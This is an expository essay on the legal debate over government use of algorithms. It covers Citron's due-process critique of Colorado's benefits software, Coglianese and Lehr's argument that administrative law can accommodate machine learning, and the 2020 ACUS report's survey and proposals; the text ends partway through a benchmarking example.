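# Government by Algorithm and the Legal Debate on Automated Federal Agencies

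## The law of agency decisions and Citron's 2008 case for new safeguards

US government agencies use software to help decide who gets benefits, who may board a plane and which parents owe child support. Legal scholars disagree about what the law should require when software makes such a decision or shapes one that an official signs. Some think the existing law of agency decisions needs only a few adjustments, while others think automation removes the conditions under which that law works. Four law professors, one of them also a state supreme court justice, addressed the question in *Government by Algorithm*, a February 2020 report to a small federal body.

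The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal agency that studies the procedures of other agencies and recommends improvements, which they do not have to adopt. Its recommendations come from an assembly of up to 101 people, including senior officials, academics and practicing lawyers, which usually meets twice a year.

Much of the legal debate about automated agencies goes back to Danielle Citron's 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process*, which the 2020 report cites. A commentary at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, written before the article came out, called it the opening chapter of a new field of legal study. Citron later returned to the subject with Ryan Calo. Her 2008 argument assumes some knowledge of administrative law, and a single claim for disability benefits illustrates most of what a reader needs.

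### One disability claim under the existing law

A hotel maid named Campbell applied to the Social Security Administration for disability benefits because of a back condition and high blood pressure. An administrative law judge, an agency official who hears individual cases, held a hearing and found that Campbell could not return to her old job, but that she was 52 and could still do "light work," according to *SSR 83-46c* (1983), the agency's ruling describing the case. The remaining question was whether the economy held jobs for someone like her. The agency had already answered it in the medical-vocational guidelines of 1978, a published table that lawyers call the grid. The agency adopted the grid to make its decisions more consistent and efficient, according to the article *Heckler v. Campbell and the Grid*. The judge applied the grid and found that Campbell was not disabled.

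The agency made its findings about Campbell's back and age through adjudication, in which it decides a particular case. It created the grid through rulemaking, in which it sets general rules. When government takes away a person's property or liberty based on the facts of her case, procedural due process entitles her to notice and a chance to be heard, and "property" here includes benefits that a statute grants. A general rule affects too many people for each to be heard individually. Instead, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that sets default procedures for federal agencies, usually requires notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, considers the public's responses, and gives its reasons when it issues the final version. Citron traces the distinction to two tax cases from Denver. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that property owners had a right to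 be heard on a special tax that depended on their own circumstances. In 1915 it refused a hearing to people who objected to an across-the-board tax.

An appeals court ruled that the agency should have done more to show Campbell which jobs she could do. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), holding that an agency need not prove a fact again at every hearing if rulemaking has already tested it fairly. Campbell could not dispute the fact at her hearing, but the public had been able to dispute it when the agency wrote the rule. Much of Citron's article depends on this idea that one set of safeguards can substitute for the other.

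Courts decide how elaborate a hearing due process requires by using a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 disability case. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968, and the agency stopped them after a review that began with a questionnaire in 1972. The lower courts thought he should have had a full evidentiary hearing first, as welfare recipients did. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on need. The Mathews test weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the present procedure together with the likely value of more procedure, and the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure. If the agency had been paying Campbell and then stopped, this test would have determined how much of a hearing she got beforehand.

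Two further doctrines concern the grid itself. The agency could write it only because Congress had given it the power, and the nondelegation doctrine limits how freely Congress may hand its lawmaking power to others. The Supreme Court struck down two such grants of power in 1935 but has since required very little of them, and as Citron recounts, the APA's procedures have in effect taken the doctrine's place. The grid also passed arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a court asks whether the agency had adequate reasons when it acted and disregards any justification that officials work out after someone sues.

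### Colorado's benefits system

Citron's leading example of automation is the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which the state launched in September 2004 to handle Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and welfare payments. It was a rule-based system, meaning software that applies if-then rules written by people rather than learning from data. State programmers turned the eligibility rules into decision tables, and a private contractor, EDS, built the engine that ran them. When CBMS misapplied the law, it was because someone had written the rules incorrectly.

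Citron obtained the state's release notes for the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) through a public-records request and found that programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law, and it took about two years to fix. Another cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Other errors wrongly granted benefits, such as food stamps for college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required.

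The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.93 percent before the launch to 7.42 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48 percent. In a 2006 sample of cases, state auditors found at least one error in 72 percent of food stamp applications and 41 percent of Medicaid cases. The audit figures are harder to interpret because an error in a file need not change the payment and Citron gives no matching figures for the old system. She puts the total at hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. This is a plausible extrapolation from a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month, which would come to at most about 340,000 over those 31 months.

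### How one program both decides cases and makes rules

Citron's central claim is that a system like CBMS does adjudication and rulemaking at the same time, without the safeguards of either. She illustrates it with a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts a person as homeless even during a temporary stay of up to ninety days in someone else's home, and homeless people can qualify for a larger allotment. A caseworker enters the facts into CBMS, which classifies the woman as not homeless, and the caseworker adopts that result.

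Nobody can tell her why. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has slept at a relative's house. The result may also depend on another question on the caseworker's screen, whether the applicant was a "beggar." CBMS did ask this, although no federal or state policy required it. A hearing is the remedy if the facts were wrong, but if the program contained a new rule, the public should have had a chance to comment on it. Because the woman does not know what went wrong, she does not know which procedure to demand.

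In Citron's account, programmers change the law mostly by accident. Programming languages have smaller vocabularies than human ones, and few programmers know benefits policy. Programmers also prefer questions with yes-or-no answers. Food stamp law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions, some of which refer to other exceptions that in turn refer to more. A programmer in a hurry may code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Sometimes the distortion starts with officials, whose informal office practices are coded into the software as if they were policy.

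The most contestable step in Citron's article is the claim that faulty code amounts to a new rule. A programming mistake looks more like a breach of the existing rule, and an agency that never meant to make policy will say so. Citron replies that courts look at what an agency does. She cites a federal appeals court which held that an agency had adopted a rule in practice because it had followed a mere policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. CBMS applied its distorted rules far more often, but the agency in that case at least knew what its policy was. Citron's argument becomes narrower and much stronger later in the article, where she accepts that an outright mistake, like the income limit for cancer patients, only needs fixing. She keeps notice and comment for cases like the "beggar" question, where someone seems to have made a choice that the law had left open.

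Citron also invokes the nondelegation doctrine. Lawyers already apply it to transfers of power to agencies and private parties, and she would extend it to transfers to software and the people who write it. Agency heads answer to an elected president or governor, but they cannot supervise rules they cannot see, and the programmers have neither legal authority nor policy expertise. The argument seems unlikely to succeed in court, given how seldom the Supreme Court has enforced the doctrine since 1935, but it is hard to fault as a description of who was making benefits policy in Colorado.

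### Why human review did not catch the errors

Caseworkers reviewed CBMS's answers and issued the final decisions, as they did with similar systems in California and Texas, and claimants who lost could ask for a hearing. The wrong decisions still went out. Citron attributes this to automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer's output even when it is wrong. She draws on research which found that operators trust automated answers, look less hard for contrary information, and keep relying on a system when they suspect it is malfunctioning. She therefore sees little practical difference between software that decides and software that recommends.

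Hearing officers are susceptible to the same bias, and the law provides no remedy for it. A judge must step aside if they have money at stake in a case, but not if they believe that computers do not make mistakes.

The research on automation bias covers human operators in general, including aircraft crews, and Citron cites no experiment on hearing officers. In her own Colorado example, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the program's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. These caseworkers had stopped trusting the computer but had no proper way to overrule it. Automation bias may well explain the errors that went unnoticed, but the system's design and slow repairs better explain the errors that people knew about.

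Courts are the last check on automated decisions and have the least information to work with. CBMS kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and nobody had published its code. Texas refused a request for the data model of its benefits system on the ground that computer code was not public information. In principle, a rule that appears in software without stated reasons should fail arbitrary-and-capricious review at once, but a court can't strike down a rule it doesn't know exists.

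### The Mathews test and the cost of looking inside

A claimant could challenge a faulty program by having an expert examine its code. Citron expects courts applying the Mathews test to refuse this because the expense far exceeds what one person has at stake. She thinks this calculation is wrong. An agency spends about the same on each ordinary hearing, but once a software fault is found and repaired, every later claimant benefits at almost no further cost.

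Suppose that an audit of a benefits program costs $1 million, that the program handles 100,000 claims, and that a hidden fault wrongly denies 2 percent of them, at a loss of $3,000 to each person. A court that looks at one claim compares the $1 million audit with an expected loss of $60 (2 percent of $3,000), and the audit looks absurd. Across all 100,000 claims, the expected loss is $6 million. The audit then costs $10 a claim, or $500 for each of the 2,000 people it spares a wrongful denial.

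Courts already look beyond the case in front of them when they count costs. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court considered the suspensions of nine students. Full hearings for them would not have cost much, but the Court declined to require them because schools would then have had to hold one for every later suspension. Citron asks judges to count future benefits in the same way.

The argument applies only to faults that many claims share, so an audit of the code does not help a claimant whose caseworker typed in the wrong income. An audit costs money even if it finds nothing, and even extensive findings go out of date when the legislature changes the program. Citron adds that a court should discount future benefits to their present value. She does not address the problem that a judge hearing a single claimant's case has no good way to estimate q before the audit, since the audit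 is how one would find out.

### Her remedies

Citron argues that some decisions should not be left to software. She borrows a distinction between rules, such as a speed limit of fifty miles an hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Software suits rules, but a person should apply a policy that lets people plead unusual circumstances or says that an official "may" do something.

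For the decisions that agencies do automate, Citron wants every system to produce an audit trail that records the facts of the case, who entered them, and the rule the program applied at each step. The agency could then tell the woman in the homelessness example why it refused her, and a court could check the reason. Citron would make audit trails compulsory because contractors bidding for work have an incentive to leave them out.

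Under Citron's proposals, hearing officers would be trained about automation bias and would have to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer's findings. She cites studies in which each of these measures reduced the bias. Courts would redo the Mathews calculation across all the cases, which might let a child who had lost Medicaid bring in an expert on the software.

Testing serves much of the same purpose as public comment in ordinary rulemaking. Independent policy experts would write a large set of imaginary cases with known correct answers, and the agency would run them through the program before launch, during its introduction and after every change in policy. Colorado had done little such testing. It piloted CBMS in a few counties for twenty days, then launched it statewide. A few dozen test cases about cancer patients, pregnant women and students would probably have exposed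 several of the rules described above.

Citron also wants the public to be able to see the software's rules. Vendors would release their source code, and the federal government could make this a condition of its funding. Most claimants cannot read code, but the groups that represent them can hire people who can. Review boards that include interested groups would comment on a system's design and testing. She suggests, more tentatively, that agencies not automate any policy that has not gone through rulemaking. Secrecy would remain possible for a program like the federal "No Fly" list, where safety might outweigh openness.

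In the article's abstract, Citron calls these remedies an "inquisitorial model of quality control" that can partly replace adversarial justice. The word "inquisitorial" does not appear in the body of the article, so its meaning has to be inferred from the remedies. In an adversarial system, the parties find the evidence and attack each other's case before a neutral judge, while in an inquisitorial one the official body investigates. A food stamp recipient cannot investigate a benefits program, so if finding its faults is left to her, in practice nobody finds them. Testing, record-keeping and written explanations move that job to the agency. Citron describes the test cases as a surrogate for real claimants, whose disputes would otherwise have to reveal the flaws. The agency would then be checking its own work, which may be why she wants outsiders to write the tests and read the code.

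### Audit trails and machine learning

The main difficulty with these remedies is that they fit CBMS much better than machine learning, software that derives its decision pattern from data. An audit trail in the homelessness case might have recorded that the program classed the applicant as not homeless because she had stayed with a relative. A lawyer could compare that reason with the federal definition and quickly see the mistake. A hypothetical machine-learning model might score benefit claims for likely fraud by combining three hundred pieces of information, using weights derived from past cases. A log could record the inputs, the model version and the score, but because nobody wrote the model's decision rule, the log would contain no statement of it to compare with a regulation.

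Machine learning weakens the other remedies to different degrees. The public learns less from source code when the pattern is in the learned weights. A hearing officer can say that she relied on a high score, but not what produced it. Testing is weakened least because it needs only inputs and outputs, though the test cases must have known right answers. Testers can get those answers from eligibility law, but they can check a prediction of fraud only against past investigations.

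Citron knew that not all government software was like CBMS. She includes data mining, the search for patterns in large databases, among the types that agencies use, and she notes that even the administrators of the "No Fly" program could not follow the basis of its inferences. Yet in proposing remedies she assumes that automated systems apply rules, and she calls for audit trails that show which rules were applied. That assumption was fair for the benefits systems of 2008, but an agency that uses machine learning could keep a perfect log of every decision and still be unable to give a claimant a reason she could dispute.

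## Coglianese and Lehr's case that existing law can accommodate machine learning

Nine years after Citron's article, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) concluded in *Regulating by Robot* that existing administrative and constitutional law allowed federal agencies to rely on software whose decision rule nobody had written. Cary Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, where David Lehr was then a research affiliate.

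Coglianese and Lehr consider most government uses of machine learning legally easy. The Postal Service uses it to read handwritten zip codes, which threatens nobody's rights. An agency may also use a model to decide where to send inspectors, because courts leave that choice to the agency, and some agencies already pick sites at random. Coglianese and Lehr also see no new problem when an official consults a prediction and then makes an independent judgment, although Citron's point about automation bias gives some reason to doubt that independence. The harder cases are those in which the software's output settles a matter that courts can review.

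### Two ways for software to decide

Coglianese and Lehr call the first kind of hard case "adjudicating by algorithm." Their main example is a hypothetical system at the federal agency that oversees pipeline safety. A model would combine live sensor readings with hundreds of other variables, possibly including the operator's tax returns, to predict which section of pipe was about to fail. It would then send an order to shut that section down, and no official would look at the order first.

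The second kind is "regulating by robot," in which software sets a general rule. Los Angeles already had a simple version, a machine-learning system that used data from street sensors to change the traffic lights. A red light is a general rule because it applies to every driver who reaches it.

More complicated rules need more than machine learning, because an agency has to justify a rule by its likely effects and machine learning finds patterns without showing what causes what. Coglianese and Lehr imagine the federal workplace safety agency running a simulation. Officials write several possible rules, and the program estimates how profit-seeking employers would respond to each. It then scores the results against a goal the agency has chosen and selects the rule with the highest score. Coglianese and Lehr admit that the necessary data will often be missing, since past data were collected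 without the new rule in place. Researchers have simulated the movement of infectious patients around a hospital, but they know much more about how disease spreads than most regulators know about how an industry will react.

The score in the simulation is an objective function, the quantity that developers set a model to optimize. For the program that reads zip codes, this could be the share of digits it reads correctly. Much of the legal argument depends on who chooses this quantity.

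### Nondelegation and the choice of a goal

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide any rulemaking power it hands over. Courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the "public interest." Coglianese and Lehr reason that a model cannot run without a precise, measurable goal, so a delegation to software should easily satisfy the doctrine.

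Courts have been stricter about delegations to private parties, and software might seem even less accountable. Coglianese and Lehr reply that software, unlike a private party, has no interests of its own and optimizes whatever goal officials give it. Officials can also reject its output or switch it off. They compare software to a measuring instrument and cite a 2004 case about limits on radio station ownership. In that case, a federal appeals court let the Federal Communications Commission use a private company's audience figures because the Commission still decided what served the public interest.

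All of this holds only if accountable officials choose the objective function and understand their choice, so Coglianese and Lehr warn agency heads not to leave the job to junior analysts.

The argument is harder to defend when a statute is vague. Suppose Congress tells an agency to limit radio ownership in the public interest, and the agency takes this to mean both diverse viewpoints and good local service. A simulation gives two possible rules a score out of ten for each goal. The strict rule gets 8 for diversity and 4 for service, and the loose rule gets 5 and 8. If the agency weights the goals equally, the loose rule wins by 6.5 to 6. If it gives diversity 70 percent of the weight, the strict rule wins by 6.8 to 5.9. Both calculations are correct, but the result depends on a weight that Congress never supplied.

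The delegation would probably still be lawful, because courts let human officials act on equally vague instructions. The precision of the objective function adds nothing, because it came from the agency, and the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that an agency cannot save an excessive delegation by narrowing it on its own. Coglianese and Lai (2022) nevertheless argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that the mathematical goal would satisfy even a revived nondelegation doctrine. This seems right only if Congress has written the goal, since a stricter court would presumably examine the statute rather than the code.

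Coglianese and Lehr first consider a case in which Congress authorizes the software and states its goal, but they expect it to be more common for a statute to give a decision to "the Secretary," who then turns to software. They compare this to relying on a thermometer or a subordinate. They also doubted that a court would find this use of software unreasonable under *Chevron*, the 1984 precedent that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges would now decide for themselves whether the statute allows the Secretary to use software this way.

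Coglianese and Lehr concede that the most important regulatory decisions will probably involve value judgments that nobody can turn into an objective function, and they think software can only inform those decisions. Their defense of full automation therefore covers mostly routine matters.

### Due process and error rates

For adjudication, the main rule is the Mathews test. Software does not change what a claimant stands to lose, and it may save the government a lot of money, so the result depends mainly on the risk of error. Coglianese and Lehr think this favors machine learning, because developers can measure a model's error rate on test cases before an agency uses it. They say welfare benefits may be an exception, because *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) entitles recipients to appear in person before the payments stop.

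Courts have never set a maximum acceptable error rate. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court accepted a system with an error rate of 3.3 percent, as measured by reversals on appeal. Courts have treated rates of about 50 percent as a substantial risk. Their rulings on rates in between are inconsistent. A rate of 18.96 percent counted as a "slight" risk in one case, while 11.67 percent counted as a high risk in another. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that an agency would probably be safe with a rate below 5 percent.

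Reversal rates leave out people who had a good case but never appealed. Suppose an agency wrongly cuts off 100 people out of 1,000, and 33 of them appeal and win. The reversal rate is 3.3 percent, although the agency got 10 percent of the cases wrong. A model that got 7 percent wrong would be an improvement, but comparing its error rate with the agency's reversal rate would make it look about twice as bad. Coglianese and Lehr propose a trial period with a delay between the model's prediction and the loss of benefits. People could ask for a hearing during the delay, and the agency would find out how often hearings reversed the model's predictions.

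The due process argument thus requires test cases that resemble the real ones, an error rate that courts will accept, and some way to challenge the model. A claimant can seldom tell which variable counted against her, and few lawyers could help. Coglianese and Lehr suggest review by independent statisticians or, more likely, a rulemaking before launch in which experts examine the system. This resembles Citron's proposals, but they are less definite than Citron about whether the law requires it. They write that automated adjudication may make such review necessary, and later that agencies should look hard for errors even without a legal duty.

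### Discrimination

The Constitution forbids federal agencies to discriminate on purpose. Showing that a decision harms one group more than others is not enough to prove a violation. But courts apply strict scrutiny when the government classifies people by race, and few policies survive it.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that a model can use race as an input without classifying people in the way the Supreme Court rejected in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), where a university's admissions system gave twenty points to every applicant from an underrepresented minority. A machine-learning model usually has no such fixed bonus. The same variable can raise one person's score and lower another's, depending on their other data. Leaving race out can also harm a minority, because a model that ignores group membership will mostly fit the pattern of the larger group.

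This reasoning depends on officials acting in good faith, on the model not consistently favoring one group, and on judges accepting a distinction that no court had yet drawn for software. It is probably the weakest of the four arguments. Coglianese and Lehr expected some judges to treat any use of race as suspect. Judges became more likely to do so in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

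Coglianese and Lehr's view of test results also conflicts with their due process argument. An agency might test a model, see that it produces worse results for one group, and adopt it anyway. They deny that this would show the harm was foreseeable, since test results may not carry over to the real world. For example, the tax returns that officials audited in past years differ from the full set of returns filed this year. But if test results do not carry over, the error rate they rely on to satisfy the Mathews test is weak evidence of accuracy. An agency should not be able to use its tests as proof of accuracy and then dismiss them when they reveal a disparity.

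Coglianese and Lehr call unequal effects on different groups perhaps the most acute policy concern in their article, and they urge agencies to reduce these disparities even where the Constitution does not require it.

### Transparency and the thermometer

An agency facing arbitrary-and-capricious review has to explain what it did, and machine learning cannot support the usual explanation that X causes Y. Coglianese and Lehr think courts will instead accept an explanation that discloses the algorithm's objective function, input variables and method of optimization. They expect judges to defer to agencies on the technical details, as the Supreme Court did in 1983 when it upheld nuclear regulators' assumption that long-term waste storage would have no environmental impact.

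The Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records statute, exempts trade secrets and some law enforcement information, so a contractor might not have to reveal its optimization method. The public would then know the agency's goal but not exactly how the software was optimized to meet it. Coglianese and Lehr encourage agencies to publish more than the minimum, including earlier versions of a model and charts of how its predictions vary with each input.

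Their argument works only if courts keep deferring to agencies and accept a general account of the system as a reason for a particular decision. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) defends relying on such an account by comparing the system to a thermometer. An official who penalizes a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works.

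The comparison is weaker for predictions. A food company that distrusts the thermometer can use its own, but a pipeline operator told that its pipe is about to fail may have nothing to measure. Once the pipe is shut, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge this in a footnote and conclude that the operator would have to look for errors in the algorithm itself. That would be hard for a pipeline company, and a person claiming benefits would be far less likely to succeed.

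### Cuéllar's more cautious view

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later co-wrote *Government by Algorithm*, was a justice of the California Supreme Court when he wrote "Cyberdelegation and the Administrative State," a 2016 working paper that became a book chapter in 2017. "Cyberdelegation" is his term for relying on computer programs to make government decisions. He saw benefits in it, and wrote in *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) that thoughtful use of computers could make decisions more consistent.

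Cuéllar was less confident about human control than Coglianese and Lehr, who consider it secure as long as officials specify the software and can override it. He warned in The Regulatory Review that responsibility could be spread between an agency's leaders and whoever, or whatever, designed the software. Decisions might then rest on grounds that the people involved could not understand or explain. He also expected automation to complicate public deliberation, though he admitted that agencies offer little of it now. In a companion essay there, *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, he added the risk of cyberattack.

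Two of Cuéllar's points, which Coglianese and Lehr cite in their notes, create problems for their argument. He thought it difficult to police the line between software that decides and software that supports a decision, and Coglianese and Lehr use that line to separate hard cases from easy ones. He also observed that people who agree on a general goal rarely agree on how an agency should carry it out. In the radio example, everyone could favor the public interest and still disagree about how much weight to give diversity. The two sides differ mostly in emphasis. Cuéllar was writing about trade-offs, while Coglianese and Lehr were mainly asking what a court would allow.

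### From lawful to desirable

In 2017 Coglianese and Lehr argued fairly confidently that responsible automation would be lawful. They were more guarded in arguing that it would often be worthwhile, which they said should be judged case by case. Calo and Citron later objected that passing legal tests does not make an automated agency legitimate.

Coglianese's next project, a December 2020 report to ACUS titled *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, dealt mainly with when an agency should replace a human process. He began with the weaknesses of human decision-makers, such as fatigue and limited memory, because the alternative to software is an ordinary, fallible official. ACUS lists the report and *Government by Algorithm* among the project documents for its *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a statement advising agencies.

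Coglianese and Lai find no intrinsic legal barrier to automation, but they advise administrators to ask whether a task meets the preconditions for AI and whether the tool is likely to outperform the present process. They also want agencies to plan for controversy. They cite estimates that algorithms could reduce jailing in bail decisions by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime, and could help water-pollution inspectors identify up to 600 percent more violators. Both figures are projections of what would happen if officials used the algorithms. Because they concern predictions of behavior, they are less informative about benefit claims, where the question is often whether someone meets a legal standard.

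Coglianese went further in his 2021 essay, arguing that automation might serve the values of administrative law better than the present system does, by making agencies more expert and accountable. Software does not take bribes, and it applies the same goal in every office, while human officials' decisions vary widely. A 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one Social Security office found that some granted fewer than 10 percent of disability claims and others more than 90 percent.

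Differences that large are hard to defend, but a system can decide cases consistently and still get them wrong, as Colorado's benefits system showed. A model trained on those fifteen judges' decisions would also learn from the ones they got wrong. Coglianese would have agencies validate a system before abandoning the human process. Agencies could run it on randomly selected cases that officials also decide in the normal way, and panels of experts could examine the disagreements.

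Coglianese's main reservation is about empathy. The Mathews test gives almost no weight to listening or concern, so an accurate and inexpensive system could pass it even if claimants never spoke to anyone. Coglianese and Lehr had already urged officials to keep engaging empathically with the public in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*. In 2021 Coglianese proposed that courts consider a "right to human empathy," under which agencies would offer human contact and help when software decides something important. He opposed a right to a human decision because it would preserve human errors as well as human contact.

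Coglianese hopes that automation will free officials to spend more time with the public, which now takes up about 2 percent of federal employees' working time. Agencies are not required to use the time that way, and those that do will save less money, which weakens the cost argument for automation under the Mathews test. It is also unclear what a sympathetic official could do, other than listen, for a claimant who turned out to be right, because giving officials the power to change results would bring back much of the human decision-making that Coglianese wants to avoid.

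## What the 2020 report and the ACUS Statement proposed

Coglianese and Lehr argued mostly from hypothetical systems, such as the model that shuts down pipelines. ACUS commissioned a study of what federal agencies were actually doing, and *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reported the results. David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho of Stanford led the project with Catherine Sharkey of New York University and Cuéllar. About three dozen lawyers and computer scientists worked on it.

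### Federal agencies' use of AI in 2019

The researchers started from ACUS's list of roughly 300 federal agencies and offices. They dropped those with fewer than 400 employees, along with military and intelligence bodies, which left 142. Between January and August 2019 they searched agency websites, press releases, congressional testimony and other public sources for signs of AI, which they defined as machine learning. They found 157 uses at 64 agencies, or 45 percent of the 142.

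This count is generous because it includes agencies that had only made plans. Just 53 of the 157 uses, about a third, were in full operation. But a search of public sources misses any tool an agency did not disclose, so the true figure could have been higher or lower.

The team's computer scientists rated only 12 percent of the uses as highly sophisticated, which Engstrom and colleagues took as a sign that government was falling behind the private sector. But the public documents were too vague for the team to rate 61 percent of the uses. It rated 31 percent of the rest as highly sophisticated. These figures describe 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared.

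Agency staff had built 84 of the tools, or 53 percent, and commercial contractors about a third. This surprised the researchers, because much of the literature concerned software that agencies buy. They argue that staff who know an agency's work are more likely to build tools that follow its law. Their best example is Insight, which Kurt Glaze, a lawyer turned programmer, built at the Social Security Administration. Insight checks draft disability decisions for more than thirty kinds of error, such as a finding that a claimant can do a job that her impairment rules out.

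The survey left out rule-based systems and state agencies, so Colorado's benefits system, the source of Citron's worst examples, would have been excluded on both counts. In a footnote to *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, a longer legal argument that grew out of the project, Engstrom and Ho (2020) acknowledge that their definition may exclude the systems that much of the scholarship focuses on. They add that lawsuits over those systems have mostly concerned poor notice and harsh fines, not software that nobody could understand. That is a fair reason to study machine learning separately, but the survey can't show how well automated government had worked overall, because it omits the kind of system with the best-documented failures.

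### The case for ordinary administrative law

Engstrom and colleagues thought that legal scholars had argued too abstractly and relied too much on the Constitution, especially procedural due process. Only a few had looked at the statutes that govern agencies, and most of those had offered a "surface-level tour" of the doctrines. The works they cite for this are Citron's article, Coglianese and Lehr's, and a chapter on cyberdelegation by Cuéllar, who co-wrote the criticism.

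They expected the Constitution to matter less because courts avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds. A judge who can strike down a tool under the APA will not go on to ask whether it also violates due process. They therefore expected most regulation of these tools to happen in "the streets of administrative law."

The charge of abstraction fits Coglianese and Lehr fairly well. Engstrom and Ho also direct it at Citron, who they say refers to real systems only occasionally. This is unfair, because her article reports more than nine hundred incorrect rules in Colorado's software, although she could not have learned much about machine learning from it.

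The answers remain unclear under administrative law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, uses machine learning to identify traders and investment advisers who may be breaking the law. A model that nobody can interpret might make such choices even harder for a court to examine. But to use a model, an agency has to write down priorities that its investigators previously left unwritten, and this could give a judge something definite to review.

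It is equally unclear when a model counts as a rule that requires notice and comment. The Social Security Administration put its grid of available jobs through that process before applying it to claimants like Campbell. The agency later introduced a model that predicts which disability claims are likely to succeed, so that staff can grant them quickly. It issued a rule to set up the program, but Engstrom and Ho could not say whether the law required the agency to disclose more about the model. They wrote in 2020 that no algorithm supporting enforcement or adjudication had yet gone through notice and comment as a rule in its own right.

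Although Engstrom and colleagues criticize Citron, they also draw on her work. They agree that the Mathews test overlooks the scale at which software operates, share her concern about automation bias, and cite her proposals for testing and audit trails. They add the opposite concern, that experienced judges may ignore a tool even when it is better than they are. Evidence from Insight suggests that some distrust was reasonable. When the agency's inspector general surveyed Insight's users, 20 percent said the errors it flagged were inaccurate, and 35 percent said they had no way to suggest improvements.

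Engstrom and colleagues also ask whether due process implies a right to a human decision-maker. They suggest that something may be lost when software enforces the law, even perfectly, but they set the question aside as beyond their scope. This is understandable in a study of tools that mostly advised officials. But because their proposals all concern how an agency adopts a tool or how well the tool works, none would help a person who objects to having software decide her case at all.

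### Notice and comment, or an oversight board

The most modest of Engstrom and colleagues' three proposals is to adapt the APA so that some tools go through notice and comment before an agency uses them. They suggest that this requirement could depend on whether staff must use the tool or may ignore it, or on the score at which the tool flags a case.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 investment advisers a risk score between 0 and 1. If investigators look at everyone who scores above 0, the model changes nothing. A threshold of 0.5 might flag 200 advisers, and a threshold of 0.9 might flag 20. Investigators will probably pay little attention to the other 980, so the software makes most of the decisions when the threshold is high. A high threshold also lets more wrongdoers escape, while a low one subjects more honest advisers to investigation. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse,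 and the public can comment usefully on that without understanding the model.

Engstrom and Ho add that the case for public comment is stronger if officials lack the time or independence to review the tool's output, or if the tool favors some groups over others. A system that speeds up certain disability claims, for instance, might leave people who apply on paper waiting longer. They also consider comment better suited to benefits than to enforcement, where firms could use details about the tool to avoid detection.

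They do not want notice and comment for every tool. The Social Security Administration has one that only groups similar appeals, and a long public process for such a tool would discourage agencies from improving their technology. In notice and comment, the public would also see a model only as it was at one moment. The SEC retrains one of its models as investigators refer more cases for enforcement, so the version in use might not be the one people commented on.

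Courts could check tools after the fact, but a lawsuit usually fixes only one person's case. If Insight failed to recognize a limitation common among people with chronic back pain, a claimant who proved it would get her benefits, but the next claimant would face the same fault. Engstrom and Ho would let the court order the agency to fix the software. They also suggest relaxing the rule in *Chaney*.

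But they doubt that judges and litigants can handle the technical questions. When Arkansas began using an algorithm to set home care hours for disabled Medicaid recipients, the recipients' lawyer obtained it as a 21-page printout. A state court stopped the program in 2018 because the state had failed to notify people of the change, not because of any fault in the algorithm.

A second proposal is an oversight board, either inside each agency or as a separate body with authority over all of them. Technologists, lawyers and agency officials would sit on it, and Engstrom and Ho would add academics and outside groups such as disability advocates. The board would check whether tools complied with the law and recommend changes. It could monitor a tool over time, which notice and comment cannot do, and agencies with similar caseloads could share a board.

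Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that a board would have drawbacks. It would take up the time of the few people in government who understand AI, and they observe that "the solution to bad bureaucracy is not necessarily more bureaucracy." It could mainly just make recommendations. Above all, it would have little information to work with unless the agency was already measuring what its tools did.

### Prospective benchmarking

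Agencies often lack good evidence of whether a tool works. The Social Security Administration reported that sorting similar appeals together raised productivity by 7 percent and cut errors by 12.5 percent. But each branch chose whether to take part, and a branch with an energetic manager might be more likely both to volunteer and to improve without the tool.

Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking to solve this problem. When an agency adopts a tool, it sets aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without it, then compares the results with those of cases decided with the tool's help.

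In an example with invented figures, the agency has 10,000 disability appeals and switches Insight off for 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Reviewers later send back 15 percent of these 1,000 decisions, or 150, because of errors. Of the 9,000 decisions made with Insight, they send back 12 percent, or 1,080.

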